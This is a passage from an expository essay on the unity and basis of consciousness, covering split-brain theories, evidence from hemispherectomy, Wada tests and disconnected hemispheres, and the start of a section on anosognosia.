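Roelofs accepts that a mind might contain smaller minds, which might contain smaller ones still, an idea Nagel thought absurd. On Roelofs's view, we should treat minds as we treat brains. We say that a brain is one thing and also billions of neurons, and we don't think there is a deep fact about whether a split brain is one brain or two. On this view, each hemisphere is conscious, and the brain they compose is conscious because of their experiences and the relations between them. The whole mind is well unified in an intact brain and less so after a callosotomy. In the "hot" and "dog" trial, the right hemisphere experiences "hot", the left experiences "dog", and the whole brain has both experiences, but not as parts of a single view of the screen.

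For this to work, experiences in different subjects have to be capable of being joined, and Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, sets out an argument that they can't be. Suppose the left hemisphere's experience of "dog" is joined to the right hemisphere's experience of "hot", as it might be in an intact brain:

1. There must then be a larger experience that includes both.
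2. Every experience has a subject, so some subject has the larger experience, and therefore also has "hot" and "dog".
3. If an experience can belong to only one subject, this subject must be the left hemisphere, because it has "dog", and also the right hemisphere, because it has "hot".
4. But then the two hemispheres are the same subject, which contradicts the assumption that they are different.

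Roelofs would give up the assumption that an experience can belong to only one subject. The left hemisphere and the whole brain can both have the experience of "dog", just as a kitchen and the house around it can contain the same stove. Such sharing probably requires the subjects to overlap, so it doesn't follow that two separate people could share an experience.

It is also hard to imagine what it would be like for the left hemisphere to have an experience that is joined to one it doesn't have. Roelofs compares this to looking at a mug, when we see only the front but are aware of the back as something present that we can't see. The comparison makes the idea easier to grasp, but our awareness of the back is part of our own experience and doesn't link it to anyone else's.

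Of these answers, this is the closest to saying that unity is a relation between brain parts, but it begins with parts that are already conscious. If each hemisphere is conscious because of smaller conscious parts, we eventually reach either conscious atoms, as panpsychists believe, or parts that are not conscious but whose interactions produce experience. Roelofs's account of unity does not explain how the interactions could produce it. The account also conflicts with integrated information theory, whose exclusion postulate rules out overlapping subjects. Blackmon argues for overlapping subjects partly from the fact that people can survive with one hemisphere.

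### Which answers an experiment could test

The switch model makes the clearest prediction. If only one hemisphere is conscious at a time, a patient should not be able to perceive and correct two different mistakes at once, one with each hemisphere, unless unconscious processing can do the same. The other answers allow it. An experimenter could give each hemisphere its own demanding task, with errors to correct, and check whether the corrections overlap in time or alternate. Overlap would be strong evidence against switching, but alternation would be weaker evidence for it, because two conscious hemispheres might still compete for shared resources. In an early study of finger tapping, maximum effort by one hemisphere reduced the other's capacity, apparently through the brainstem.

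Two streams, partial unity and the composite view are much harder to tell apart, because on all three the patient says "dog", picks the flame and turns towards the siren. They differ on whether she has one experience of the siren or two, and whether any subject has both words. More unified behaviour would not settle the matter either. Pinto's team argued that DDC remains a single agent and so has a unified consciousness. Schechter and Bayne (2021) discuss this inference in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*. But Schechter thinks the hemispheres coordinate movements at a fairly low level, below intentions, so two agents could produce the same responses.

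These answers may not be just different descriptions of the same facts. If the patient felt a severe pain instead of hearing the siren, it would matter morally whether she had one pain or two. On the two-streams view she could have two, while on the composite view a single pain could belong to several overlapping subjects. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about how much pain she is in should also think there is a fact about which answer is right, even if no behaviour could reveal it. The disagreement about whether R and L are one person is more plausibly about words, because it depends partly on what we want to use the concept of a person for.

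### Producing experience and unifying it

The claim that interactions between brain parts make a brain conscious is separate from the claim that they make its experiences belong to one subject, and someone can accept either one and reject the other. Interactions within each hemisphere might produce experience, while something else, such as having a single body, makes all the experiences belong to one subject. Or, as some panpsychists think, the smallest parts of the brain might be conscious without interacting, and need to interact only to form a larger subject. Integrated information theory includes both claims and uses the same measure for each.

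Callosotomy provides much more evidence about the unity of consciousness than about what produces experience. Except for those who think the right hemisphere is an automaton, everyone in this debate accepts that either hemisphere can support experience after the cut. They disagree about whether the experiences of the words "hot" and "dog" belong to the same subject and, if so, whether she has them together.

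Even the claim that unity is a relation can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a family. John and Mary Jackson might count as relatives because both belong to the Jackson family, or because a chain of parents and children connects them. Bayne's account is like the first explanation, because he holds that experiences are unified by being parts of one total experience. The philosopher Barry Dainton's is like the second, because he starts with a basic relation of being experienced together. Dainton's relation holds between experiences, not between pieces of brain. It might turn out to consist in signals passing between neurons, but that would have to be discovered separately.

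The question about producing experience is easier to study in a patient with only one hemisphere, because there is no second hemisphere whose experiences might belong to someone else.

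## Consciousness with only one working hemisphere

In 1844 the English doctor Arthur Wigan argued that everyone has two minds. Draaisma explains in *Het tweevoudige brein van Arthur Wigan* that Wigan's evidence included dozens of recorded cases in which someone had lost a whole hemisphere to disease or injury and remained the same person. Wigan also cited the Paris anatomist Jean Cruveilhier, whose atlas showed brains with one hemisphere shrunk to half its normal size. The other hemisphere had apparently been enough for a normal life.

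In *A New View of Insanity*, Wigan concluded that each hemisphere is a complete organ of thought, so a person with two hemispheres has two minds. He thought healthy people don't notice this because one hemisphere dominates the other, and that insanity begins when the dominant one loses control. *Nineteenth-century ideas on hemisphere differences and "duality of mind"* (Harrington, 1985) describes a savage review by John Elliotson. Elliotson wrote that if a person needs two brains to do two things at once, then a countryman who walks through London with a stick, talking, listening and staring, needs at least five.

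Wigan's evidence was poor by modern standards, since a shrunken hemisphere may still work and nobody in 1844 could examine a living brain. Later cases have largely confirmed that one hemisphere is enough for experience. But it doesn't follow that people with two hemispheres have two minds, because hemispheres that could each support a mind alone may support a single mind together.

### What people can do after a hemispherectomy

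Surgeons have removed hemispheres since the 1920s, at first to treat tumours and now mostly to stop severe seizures caused by damage on one side. An anatomical hemispherectomy often removes the deep structures on the diseased side as well as the cortex. It leaves the brainstem and everything beneath the cortex on the healthy side, so the remaining hemisphere still has its half of the thalamus and the signals that keep it awake.

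Patients lose sight in the half of the visual field opposite the missing hemisphere and are weak on that side of the body. The neurologist John Freeman told Scientific American that they can walk and run, and some can dance, but they lose the use of the hand on that side. Losing the left hemisphere impairs speech in most people, though less in those who are young at the time. Many patients recover nearly all their language even when the missing hemisphere was the one that controlled it. Some finish college and hold regular jobs (Blackmon 2016, *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*).

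The best-studied group is six adults who had surgery as children. In *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) gave them intelligence tests on which the general population averages 100.

| Hemisphere removed | Cause of seizures | Age at surgery | Age in study | Verbal score | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
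| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 7 years | 29 | 105 | 74 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 6 years | 22 | 101 | 95 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 8 years | 22 | 109 | 89 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 11 years | 31 | 118 | 86 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 4 years | 20 | 109 | 95 |
| Right | Malformed cortex | 3 months | 21 | 91 | 72 |

Rasmussen's encephalitis is a rare inflammation that usually affects one hemisphere. All six people did better on the verbal part of the test than on the perceptual part, including the two without a left hemisphere. The researchers chose patients who were doing well, so the scores show what one hemisphere can support rather than how the typical patient performs. One clear case is enough to support a claim about what experience requires, so these scores are the right kind of evidence for it.

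### Scans of six people with one hemisphere

The researchers also scanned the six at rest. They divided the cortex of the remaining hemisphere into 200 areas belonging to seven networks, such as those for vision and attention, and measured how closely activity in these areas rose and fell together. They compared the results with those from single hemispheres of six matched healthy adults and of 1,482 people in a database.

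The correlations within each network were about as strong as in healthy people, but those between networks were unusually strong. Four of the six participants were above the 95th percentile of the large sample, and a fifth participant was above the 90th. Head movement in the scanner did not seem to explain this.

Kliemann and colleagues suggest that the brain may have increased communication between its networks to support thought and conscious experience with half the usual cortex. The evidence for this is weak. In their own preliminary results, participants with greater cognitive difficulties seemed to have more unusual connectivity, so people who recover well may have more normal connectivity. And *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* reports that correlations between networks were strongest in hemispheres that surgeons had disconnected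 and left in the skull, where strong correlations can hardly be a sign of recovery.

The scans also don't reliably show whether someone is conscious. In healthy people, activity in the default mode network tends to fall when activity in the attention networks rises. Researchers have linked changes in this pattern to sleep deprivation and general anaesthesia. Two of the six participants lacked the pattern, yet both were awake and could take an intelligence test. We know these people are conscious from what they say and do, as we do with anyone else.

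All six participants lost a hemisphere by the age of 11, and a child's brain can reorganise extensively. Someone who believes that experience normally requires both hemispheres could therefore argue that these brains may have built a substitute for the missing interaction. This is why evidence from people who lose a hemisphere as adults is so important.

### Losing a hemisphere as an adult

*Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral Hemisphere* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) reports on four adults, one of whom had surgery at 20. All four had finished high school and had roughly average intelligence. They described some trouble in everyday social life, such as having few friends or misreading gestures, but in the laboratory they made small talk and laughed at jokes. While they watched a short animated film, their remaining hemisphere showed two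 distinct networks, one for thinking about other people's thoughts and feelings and one for thinking about their pain. In healthy people, both networks span the two hemispheres.

The case of the patient who had surgery at 20 is less decisive than it first seems, because all four people had begun having seizures by the age of 11. The patient's healthy hemisphere may have been taking over for years before the operation.

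A man in Copenhagen was healthy until 2014, when, at 39, he had a stroke that destroyed nearly all of his right hemisphere. Three years later he went back to part-time work as a graphic designer. When Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022, *Case Report*) tested him six years after the stroke, he was fully alert and spoke fluently. He could walk, although his left side was weak and he could not see to the left.

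His scores were mostly in the low normal range. He got 26 out of 30 on a general test of cognition, with full marks for attention, language, and knowing the date and place. He crossed out 53 of 54 stars scattered over a page, so he was not ignoring the left side of things, a common problem after damage to the right hemisphere. He did badly at recognising objects in incomplete pictures, getting 8 right out of 20, compared with a normal average of 13.

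Fisher and colleagues compared his left hemisphere with the left hemispheres of 20 healthy people and found the same increase in correlation between networks, on average two standard deviations above normal. But he is one person, the comparison group was mostly younger, and nobody had scanned him before the stroke. The result is interesting mainly because it resembles the one from childhood patients, and his conversation and job are much better evidence about his experience.

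A defender of the interhemispheric claim could reply that the stroke spared some tissue on the right, including parts of the inner surface of the occipital and temporal lobes. No surgeon cut this man's corpus callosum, so the spared tissue may still exchange signals with the left hemisphere, and BT's case suggests that a small connection at the back of the brain can do a great deal. This is possible, but the spared tissue doesn't even give him sight on his left, and it would be remarkable if his whole capacity for experience depended on it.

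He also had six years to adapt. Soon after the stroke he was barely responsive, scoring 5 on a coma scale that runs from 3 to 15. His brain was swelling dangerously at the time, which can impair the healthy side and the brainstem too, so his coma is weak evidence that a left hemisphere on its own is unconscious until it reorganises.

### One hemisphere asleep for a few minutes

In the Wada test, an anaesthetic abruptly puts one hemisphere to sleep, so the brain has no time to reorganise. For a few minutes the patient attempts language and memory tasks with the hemisphere that is still awake. After the drug wears off, the doctor repeats the test on the other side. According to Blackmon, patients perform worse than usual but show the normal signs of being conscious, whichever hemisphere is asleep.

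The patient can still talk during the test unless the drug has silenced the hemisphere that controls speech, in which case the doctor has to judge whether the patient is conscious from their responses to the tasks. The test therefore gives some evidence about an adult's right hemisphere working alone. This is hard to get in any other way, since the man in Copenhagen kept his left hemisphere, and the people who lost the left one as children were people whose language had often moved to the right.

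Some patients have posted accounts online of what it was like to try to name objects with one hemisphere asleep. These accounts should be read with caution. If the speaking hemisphere was asleep, the patient is using it to describe minutes when it was not working, and P.S.'s story about the shovel and the chicken coop shows how easily the left hemisphere can produce a plausible account of something it had no information about. An account is more convincing if the patient's speaking hemisphere stayed awake, because a doctor can check it against what the patient said at the time.

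A bigger problem with the test is that the drug usually reaches only two of the three main arteries that supply a hemisphere. The one it misses feeds the visual areas at the back. If Koch is right that experience arises mainly at the back of the cortex, the drug often spares the region that matters most for experience, and an intact corpus callosum still connects that region to the other hemisphere. Blackmon points out that doctors do, in rare cases, anaesthetise an entire hemisphere.

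These cases are all imperfect evidence, but their weaknesses differ. Patients who have had an anatomical hemispherectomy have no second hemisphere, but they have usually had years to adapt. The Wada test leaves no time for adaptation, though part of the second hemisphere may still be working. A defender of the interhemispheric claim would need one explanation for the surgical patients, another for the Wada test and perhaps a third for the man in Copenhagen. It is much simpler to accept that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness.

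### The interactions that remain

The interhemispheric claim is therefore almost certainly false, but the general relational claim and the comparison claim could both still be true. A single hemisphere keeps its internal connections and still exchanges signals with the thalamus and brainstem. It also has its own prefrontal cortex and hippocampal region, where a monitor could be.

The experience may not even belong to the hemisphere. These patients all have a brainstem, and someone could argue that the brainstem is what is conscious and the cortex is an elaborate accessory. Blackmon objects that all the planning and self-control that depend on the prefrontal cortex would then be unconscious, which would break radically with current neuroscience. That is a reason to doubt the idea, but removing a hemisphere can't refute it, because the operation leaves the brainstem in place.

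### Does the "conscious-mind" need two hemispheres?

Wafa's third postulate is harder to test because it implies only that people with one hemisphere should lack the conscious-mind, which is the appreciation of one's own experience over time.

None of these studies tested for it directly, but some of their results are relevant. One of the four adults in the 2021 study, a 26-year-old woman, had lost her left hemisphere completely. She filled in questionnaires about how anxious she generally feels and how readily she empathises with people. Answering them required her to consider what she is like over a long period, which is the kind of thinking Wafa says the left hemisphere contributes. The man in Copenhagen lacks most of the hemisphere that supposedly provides an integrated sense of self, yet nothing in his description suggests that he lacks this sense. His trouble with incomplete pictures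 does fit the theory, since Wafa attributes filling in a perception mainly to the right hemisphere, but it supports only the idea that the hemispheres have different strengths.

Wafa's best reply is that one hemisphere can gradually learn to produce both of the self-representations that the conscious-mind requires. His wording is consistent with this, since he says that the Wada test preserves "a form of conscious experience", whereas people with hemispherectomies have a full one. If so, the conscious-mind should disappear when the Wada drug takes effect and return when it wears off, while someone who permanently loses a hemisphere should regain the conscious-mind over months or years.

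The revised theory could be tested during the Wada test. A doctor could ask a patient who can still speak how they feel now compared with a minute ago. A clear and accurate answer would count against even this version of the theory.

### Blackmon's argument that ordinary brains have many minds

Wigan inferred two minds from the fact that one hemisphere is enough for one. Blackmon reaches a similar conclusion with an extra assumption, which is that a thing's experiences depend only on its intrinsic physical properties. He then argues as follows:

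1. For some patients, there is something it is like to lose a hemisphere.
2. This consists of an experience of interacting with that hemisphere and a later experience of not interacting with it.
3. The experience of interacting depends on the intrinsic properties of something that survives the operation, namely the other hemisphere or part of it.
4. The surviving hemisphere, or part of it, therefore already had experience before the operation.

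A surgeon could have removed either hemisphere, so the argument applies to both. If we add the mind of the whole brain, an ordinary person has at least three minds. The argument also works for smaller losses. People stay conscious when a minor stroke destroys a little tissue or when a single neuron dies, so the rest of the brain must already have had a mind before the loss. Blackmon accepts that a normal brain may contain many billions of overlapping minds.

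The patient doesn't need to notice the moment of loss. Blackmon compares it to losing a wallet, which someone first experiences having and later experiences not having. But a wallet was never part of its owner, whereas an arm is, and when someone loses an arm we don't conclude that a separate one-armed person was there all along. Perhaps the whole brain had the patient's experiences before the operation and the surviving hemisphere has them now. Blackmon excludes this possibility by defining the loss as detachment from something separate. But on that definition, the fact that patients are conscious before and after surgery doesn't establish the first premise.

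His assumption about intrinsic properties supports the conclusion more directly. During a Wada test, the hemisphere that stays awake is enough for experience. If its internal state was nearly the same just before the injection, it was presumably conscious then too. Someone who accepts the assumption but denies that the hemisphere was already conscious would have to say that losing signals from the other side changes it internally in exactly the way that makes it conscious, which is possible but would be strange.

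Many relational theorists can agree with all of this. The interactions inside a hemisphere are among its intrinsic properties, so someone who thinks experience requires only such interactions has no reason to deny that each hemisphere is already conscious. Theorists must object if they think a part's consciousness also depends on what it is connected to. Supporters of integrated information theory are the clearest example. Because of the theory's exclusion postulate, they would reject the third premise and say that only the whole brain has experience before the operation.

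The drawback of rejecting the premise is that consciousness is then no longer intrinsic. The Wada test is a more concrete example of this than the argument about exact duplicates. On this view, when the drug shuts down the left hemisphere, the right one gains a mind of its own, which disappears a few minutes later as the left recovers. When the doctor then injects the other side, the left hemisphere briefly gains a mind of its own.

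A supporter of integrated information theory might compare this to a drop of water that stops being a separate drop when it joins a puddle. The comparison makes the change less mysterious, but whether something is in pain doesn't seem to depend on its surroundings the way whether a drop is separate does.

Accepting the argument also raises problems. The philosopher Peter Unger calls it absurd to suppose that one head contains billions of experiencers, and Nagel worried that any number of minds above one would be arbitrary. Blackmon replies that we may not know how much brain a mind needs, but that we didn't know this before either. This is a fair answer to Nagel, since a boundary isn't arbitrary just because we don't know where it lies.

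If Blackmon is right, a completely successful hemispherectomy may end the existence of a conscious subject, which is morally troubling. He doesn't oppose the surgery, which greatly helps many patients and usually removes a badly diseased hemisphere. But he warns against assuming that a diseased hemisphere feels nothing. If an accident destroyed a patient's healthy hemisphere and the patient survived with only the diseased one, we would not assume that the patient felt nothing.

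## The hemisphere left in the skull but disconnected

Surgeons now usually prefer to disconnect a diseased hemisphere, in an operation called a hemispherotomy, rather than remove it, because disconnection causes fewer complications. The disconnected hemisphere stays alive, but patients can't report anything that happens in it. Blackmon's warning against assuming that a diseased hemisphere feels nothing therefore applies to people alive today.

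### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, asked whether a disconnected hemisphere left in the skull might still be conscious. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that sensory input doesn't shape and that the body can't express through movement. Unresponsive patients who imagine playing tennis when asked don't have islands of awareness, because they can hear the request.

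A whole brain can also be nearly cut off from the body and the outside world. People dream while almost nothing reaches them from outside, and some have vivid and terrifying experiences under the anaesthetic ketamine. In severe cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, a person can lose all movement and much sensation, and may even appear brain-dead. Some of those who recover remember having been vividly conscious. These cases are a problem for philosophers who think that experience partly consists in an ongoing exchange between brain, body and surroundings. But an isolated hemisphere has lost its links to the thalamus and brainstem, which all these people kept, and it will never be able to describe any experiences, as they could afterwards.

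The isolation may be incomplete. Bayne and colleagues mention that a few connections may survive through the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves, and in some patients signals from the nose still reach the disconnected cortex.

### Ten children recorded while awake

Earlier electrical recordings provided little evidence about consciousness after this surgery. In *Electrophysiological Sequelae of Hemispherotomy in Ipsilateral Human Cortex* (2017), for example, Hawasli, Chacko and colleagues recorded from disconnected cortex while the patients were under general anaesthesia.

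*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro, Bayne, Seth, Massimini and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from ten awake children. Surgeons isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them, and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side in the other three. Each child had an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp, within a year before surgery and again 7 to 35 months after it. The children lay quietly, with their eyes sometimes open and sometimes closed, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. The researchers discarded every stretch of recording that contained epileptic discharges.

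They compared the two sides using the spectral exponent. Fast waves in an EEG usually have less power than slow ones, and the exponent describes how steeply power falls as frequency rises. If it is −2, waves at 10 cycles per second have a hundredth of the power of waves at 1 cycle per second. If it is −3, they have a thousandth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate more. Because the exponent compares slow waves with fast ones, the amount of tissue left affects it less than it affects the raw strength of the slow waves. The exponent also tracks consciousness in people who can't respond, including people dreaming under ketamine and people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed.

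In all ten children, the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex after surgery and was more negative there than in the matching area on the other side, which showed no consistent change. Colombo and colleagues then compared these values with those of 44 children without neurological problems, recorded awake and during a nap. On average, the isolated cortex fell between N2 and N3, the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected side was closest to wakefulness. Nine of the ten isolated areas had values outside the range for awake children, and the tenth had a lower value than all but one of those children.

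So a child could be awake and watching a cartoon while much of the cortex on one side produced a pattern like that of deep sleep, in one case nearly three years after the operation. The pattern differed from ordinary sleep in that the slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates during sleep. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, Seth says the most sensible interpretation is a state of absent or diminished consciousness.

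### Networks that survive the surgery

Brain scans had suggested that the isolated hemisphere was in better condition. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two boys about three years after surgeons had disconnected their right hemispheres. Blood flow there was about 37 per cent of the average for healthy children in one boy and 76 per cent in the other. Yet activity in different areas of the isolated hemisphere still rose and fell together in six familiar networks, including those for vision, hearing and movement. The correlation between activity in the two hemispheres was only 0.09 in one boy and 0.03 in the other, compared with typical values of 0.50 and 0.75 in healthy children of their ages.

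In one boy's scan, activity in the isolated cortex seemed correlated with activity in the cerebellum, although the surgeons had cut the pathways between them. The correlation disappeared when the researchers removed the signal from a large vein. These scans measure changes in the blood, and the whole brain shares one circulation, so blood vessels can make two areas look connected when their neurons exchange no signals. The six networks still appeared after the same correction, which makes them more believable but doesn't rule out subtler effects of blood flow.

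Blauwblomme and colleagues then tested the older boy's scan with a computer program that distinguishes minimally conscious adults from unresponsive ones. It gave the connected hemisphere a 0.96 probability of belonging with the minimally conscious adults, and the isolated hemisphere 0.65. These results are hard to interpret because the program had no category for a fully conscious person, and the boy attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. The program was also trained on data from adults with severe brain damage, whose brains may differ from his in many other ways.

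Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 patients in Bonn and 24 healthy people, focusing on the default mode network. In most of the patients, the original disease had damaged too much of this network on the isolated side, so the analysis included only eight isolated hemispheres.

The researchers chose a point towards the back of the brain, near the midline, and looked for other areas whose activity rose and fell with it. In the isolated hemispheres, as in healthy ones, these included the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex. But the usual negative correlations between this network and areas outside it were significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres.

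Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between the positive correlations in the disconnected hemispheres and those in healthy people. They call the correlations identical, but with eight hemispheres they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also acknowledge that their method blurs signals slightly, so some activity near the midline may have come from the neighboring healthy hemisphere. Severe blurring should have produced correlations between the hemispheres, though, and they found no significant ones.

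The team also had scans of two patients from before the operation. At that point, each patient had one default mode network spanning both hemispheres. One month after surgery, each hemisphere had its own version. At five months, one patient's isolated hemisphere no longer showed the link to the prefrontal cortex, so it is unclear how stable such a network is.

### Correlated activity in a sleeping cortex

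The default mode network is active in daydreaming, so one might speculate that the isolated hemisphere daydreams too. Theodor Rüber, one of the Bonn researchers, told Scientific American that he had always thought any experience in such a hemisphere would probably feel like dreaming.

However, the same networks can persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and even in coma. Bauer and colleagues accept that the default mode network isn't sufficient for consciousness, but they call it necessary. That is doubtful, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network in people who are having vivid experiences. The scans are good evidence that the isolated cortex stays organised, but weak evidence about whether it is conscious.

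The scans and EEG recordings also measure activity on very different timescales. Bauer and colleagues kept only fluctuations lasting between about 12 seconds and two minutes, whereas the spectral exponent describes waves lasting between a twentieth of a second and two seconds. Activity in two areas could rise and fall together over a minute while the faster exchanges between them keep breaking off. Normal-looking networks and sleep-like waves therefore don't contradict each other, although nobody has yet shown both in the same patients.

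The slow waves are better evidence of reduced experience than the weaker negative correlations are. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the weaker correlations point to a reduced level of consciousness, if the disconnected hemisphere has any. But Kliemann's team scanned people with one hemisphere, and two of them lacked the usual negative correlations while fully conscious.

Slow waves are not proof of unconsciousness. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. In a large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from N3 sleep said they had experienced nothing about 70 per cent of the time, but after many other awakenings they reported at least some experience.

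The type of slow wave may matter to whether there is any experience. Large, steep waves that spread across the cortex seem to come from bursts of input from the brainstem and thalamus, and sleepers who have them are more likely to report dreams. Small, shallow, local waves predict reports of no experience. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the small ones, and they can't depend on input from the brainstem or thalamus. This strengthens the case against an island of awareness, but Colombo and colleagues had only 19 electrodes on each child's head and say that denser recordings are needed to confirm it. Electrodes inside the brain would be better still, because they have revealed patches of wake-like activity in some sleepers whose scalp recordings showed only sleep.

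### Was the tissue already too sick?

Surgeons disconnect a hemisphere because a stroke, malformation or inflammation has already damaged it, and damage alone can cause slow waves. The surgery may therefore have had little to do with the slow waves.

Cui, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*. They followed 16 young children in Jinan, China, from before surgery until two years after. Before surgery, the diseased hemisphere already showed continuous slow waves in 12 children and unusually weak activity in two, and it looked normal in only two.

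Colombo and colleagues also found that, before surgery, the exponent was slightly more negative on the diseased side than on the other side, close to the values for N1 sleep. But the very slow waves typical of deep sleep, below two cycles per second, were about equally strong on both sides before surgery, and they grew stronger on the diseased side afterward in all ten children. Cui and colleagues counted waves of up to 7.5 cycles per second as slow, so the children in Jinan may not have had sleep-like waves before their operations. Disease explains some of the slowing but can't easily explain the change after surgery.

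Experiments on animals also suggest that disconnection is enough to cause sleep-like activity. When researchers cut presumably healthy cortex free from the tissue beneath it, a small block shows only occasional bursts of activity. A larger block, about the size of a single fold of the cortex, develops a slow rhythm like that of deep sleep.

Even so, the operation may affect diseased tissue more than healthy tissue. Three to four months after surgery, nine of the children in Jinan had a pattern resembling burst suppression, in which bursts of activity alternate with a second or more of almost none. True burst suppression is typical of very deep anaesthesia and coma. After a year, activity in the isolated hemisphere was mostly weak in 11 of the 16, and after two years slow waves were the main pattern in 11. These hemispheres were small and damaged, and many still produced epileptic discharges.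 Nobody knows whether a healthy human hemisphere would show the same patterns, because surgeons would not disconnect one.

### Testing the hemisphere with a magnetic pulse

A more direct test would measure the perturbational complexity index of the isolated cortex. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains that this index depends on how much the recorded response to a magnetic pulse can be compressed. A simple, local response takes less information to describe than a varied, widespread one.

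The test needs no sensory input or cooperation, so it suits a hemisphere that can't hear instructions. According to *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep*, responses to such pulses remain complex and widespread when people are dreaming or under ketamine. The test can also detect consciousness in people with strong slow waves, for whom an ordinary EEG is least reliable. The response also shows that activity in one area causes activity in another, which a correlation can't show.

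Nobody appears to have tried it on an isolated hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues list it as future work, and Bauer and colleagues were still recommending it in June 2026. One obstacle is that stimulating a brain prone to epilepsy could trigger a seizure. A complete disconnection should keep the seizure from spreading, but surgeons don't always achieve one. One child in Jinan needed a second operation when seizures returned after a year, probably because some fibres had survived the first.

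Researchers also disagree about what a result would mean. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, compare the index to body temperature, because 40°C is a sign of illness in a person but normal in a bird. Slices of cortex kept alive in a laboratory score about 0.2, which would indicate unconsciousness in a person, but slices can't report experiences, so researchers can't check whether the scale applies to them. In their reply, *From Complexity to Consciousness*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini point out that the scores of slices and people come from different techniques at different scales and should not be compared directly. They add that judging whether an animal is conscious raises a similar problem.

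The temperature objection is stronger for slices than for isolated hemispheres. An isolated hemisphere developed in a human brain, and researchers could test the patient's other hemisphere with the same equipment on the same day. A simple, local wave from the isolated side would strongly support the sleep interpretation. A complex response would be much more surprising, and we would have to take seriously the possibility that the hemisphere was an island of awareness, though we would have no idea what its experience was like.

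### Connections without arousal

The isolated hemisphere keeps many of its internal connections. In the two boys whom Blauwblomme and colleagues scanned, the surgeons had left the main fibre bundles within the hemisphere untouched. The sleep-like activity of these hemispheres suggests that a well-connected cortex isn't enough for experience, although disease had also damaged them.

The connected hemisphere also lost its links to the other hemisphere in the surgery, but its activity did not slow down. Unlike the isolated hemisphere, it still exchanged signals with the thalamus and brainstem. Both hemispheres keep this exchange after a callosotomy, which may be why cutting the corpus callosum doesn't put either of them into a sleep-like state.

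None of this refutes the general relational claim, because brain parts can be connected without interacting normally. During slow waves, neurons in the cortex repeatedly fall silent together for a moment, which interrupts any exchange between them. Under these conditions, a workspace could not keep broadcasting and feedback loops in the visual cortex could not keep running. Tononi's theory less obviously fits the evidence, because it depends on how the parts could affect each other rather than on their activity. But if an area falls silent whenever something stimulates it, it can't pass the effect on, so its capacity to influence other areas is reduced too.

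Bayne and colleagues hoped that islands of awareness could help decide between theories of consciousness. Workspace theory predicts an island only where activity ignites across frontal and parietal circuits, and higher-order theories only where the right monitoring system is active. Integrated information theory predicts experience in proportion to Φ. If the isolated hemisphere is in something like dreamless sleep, workspace and higher-order theories predict that it experiences nothing, while integrated information theory may allow a very faint experience that no existing test could confirm. To learn more, researchers would need an isolated hemisphere with wake-like activity.

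Whether such a hemisphere would be conscious depends on what the signals from below contribute. Bayne and colleagues explain the choice with a forest fire. Lightning may have started it, but a cigarette could have done so just as well. If the thalamus and brainstem only switch the cortex on, then electrical or chemical stimulation might do the same job, and interactions within the cortex would be enough for experience once something had started them. Alternatively, these structures may be part of the system whose interactions make up experience. An isolated hemisphere could then never be conscious, although a whole brain kept alive outside a body might be. (Some theorists go further and place consciousness in the brainstem itself.)

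Stimulating the hemisphere until it looked awake would not settle this. Someone who thinks the deeper structures are only a switch would conclude that it had become conscious, while someone who thinks they are part of the system would say that only its electrical activity had changed. There is also a strong moral reason not to try, because if the hemisphere became conscious, the patient's skull might contain a second subject with interests of its own and no way to perceive anything, move or ask for help.

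## Stroke patients who do not know they are paralysed

Some stroke patients are plainly conscious and talk freely, but make false statements about their own bodies. They can be asked what they experience, whereas a disconnected hemisphere cannot. Blakeslee (2005), in *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem*, describes the neuroscientist Anna Berti examining a woman whose paralysed left arm lay in her lap. When Berti asked if she could raise it, the woman said yes. The arm didn't move, but when Berti asked if she was raising it now, she said yes again.

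The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this unawareness of paralysis anosognosia in 1914. It usually follows a right-hemisphere stroke that causes hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body. Shreeve (1995), in *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body*, describes Mrs. M., a 76-year-old who knew that she was in hospital and that it was Tuesday. When the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran asked why she hadn't pointed with her paralysed left hand, she said she hadn't wanted to. A few minutes later she said the hand was her son's. Patients' actions don't always match what they say. *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, by Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, reports that some patients deny the paralysis but stay in bed, while others admit it and try to walk.

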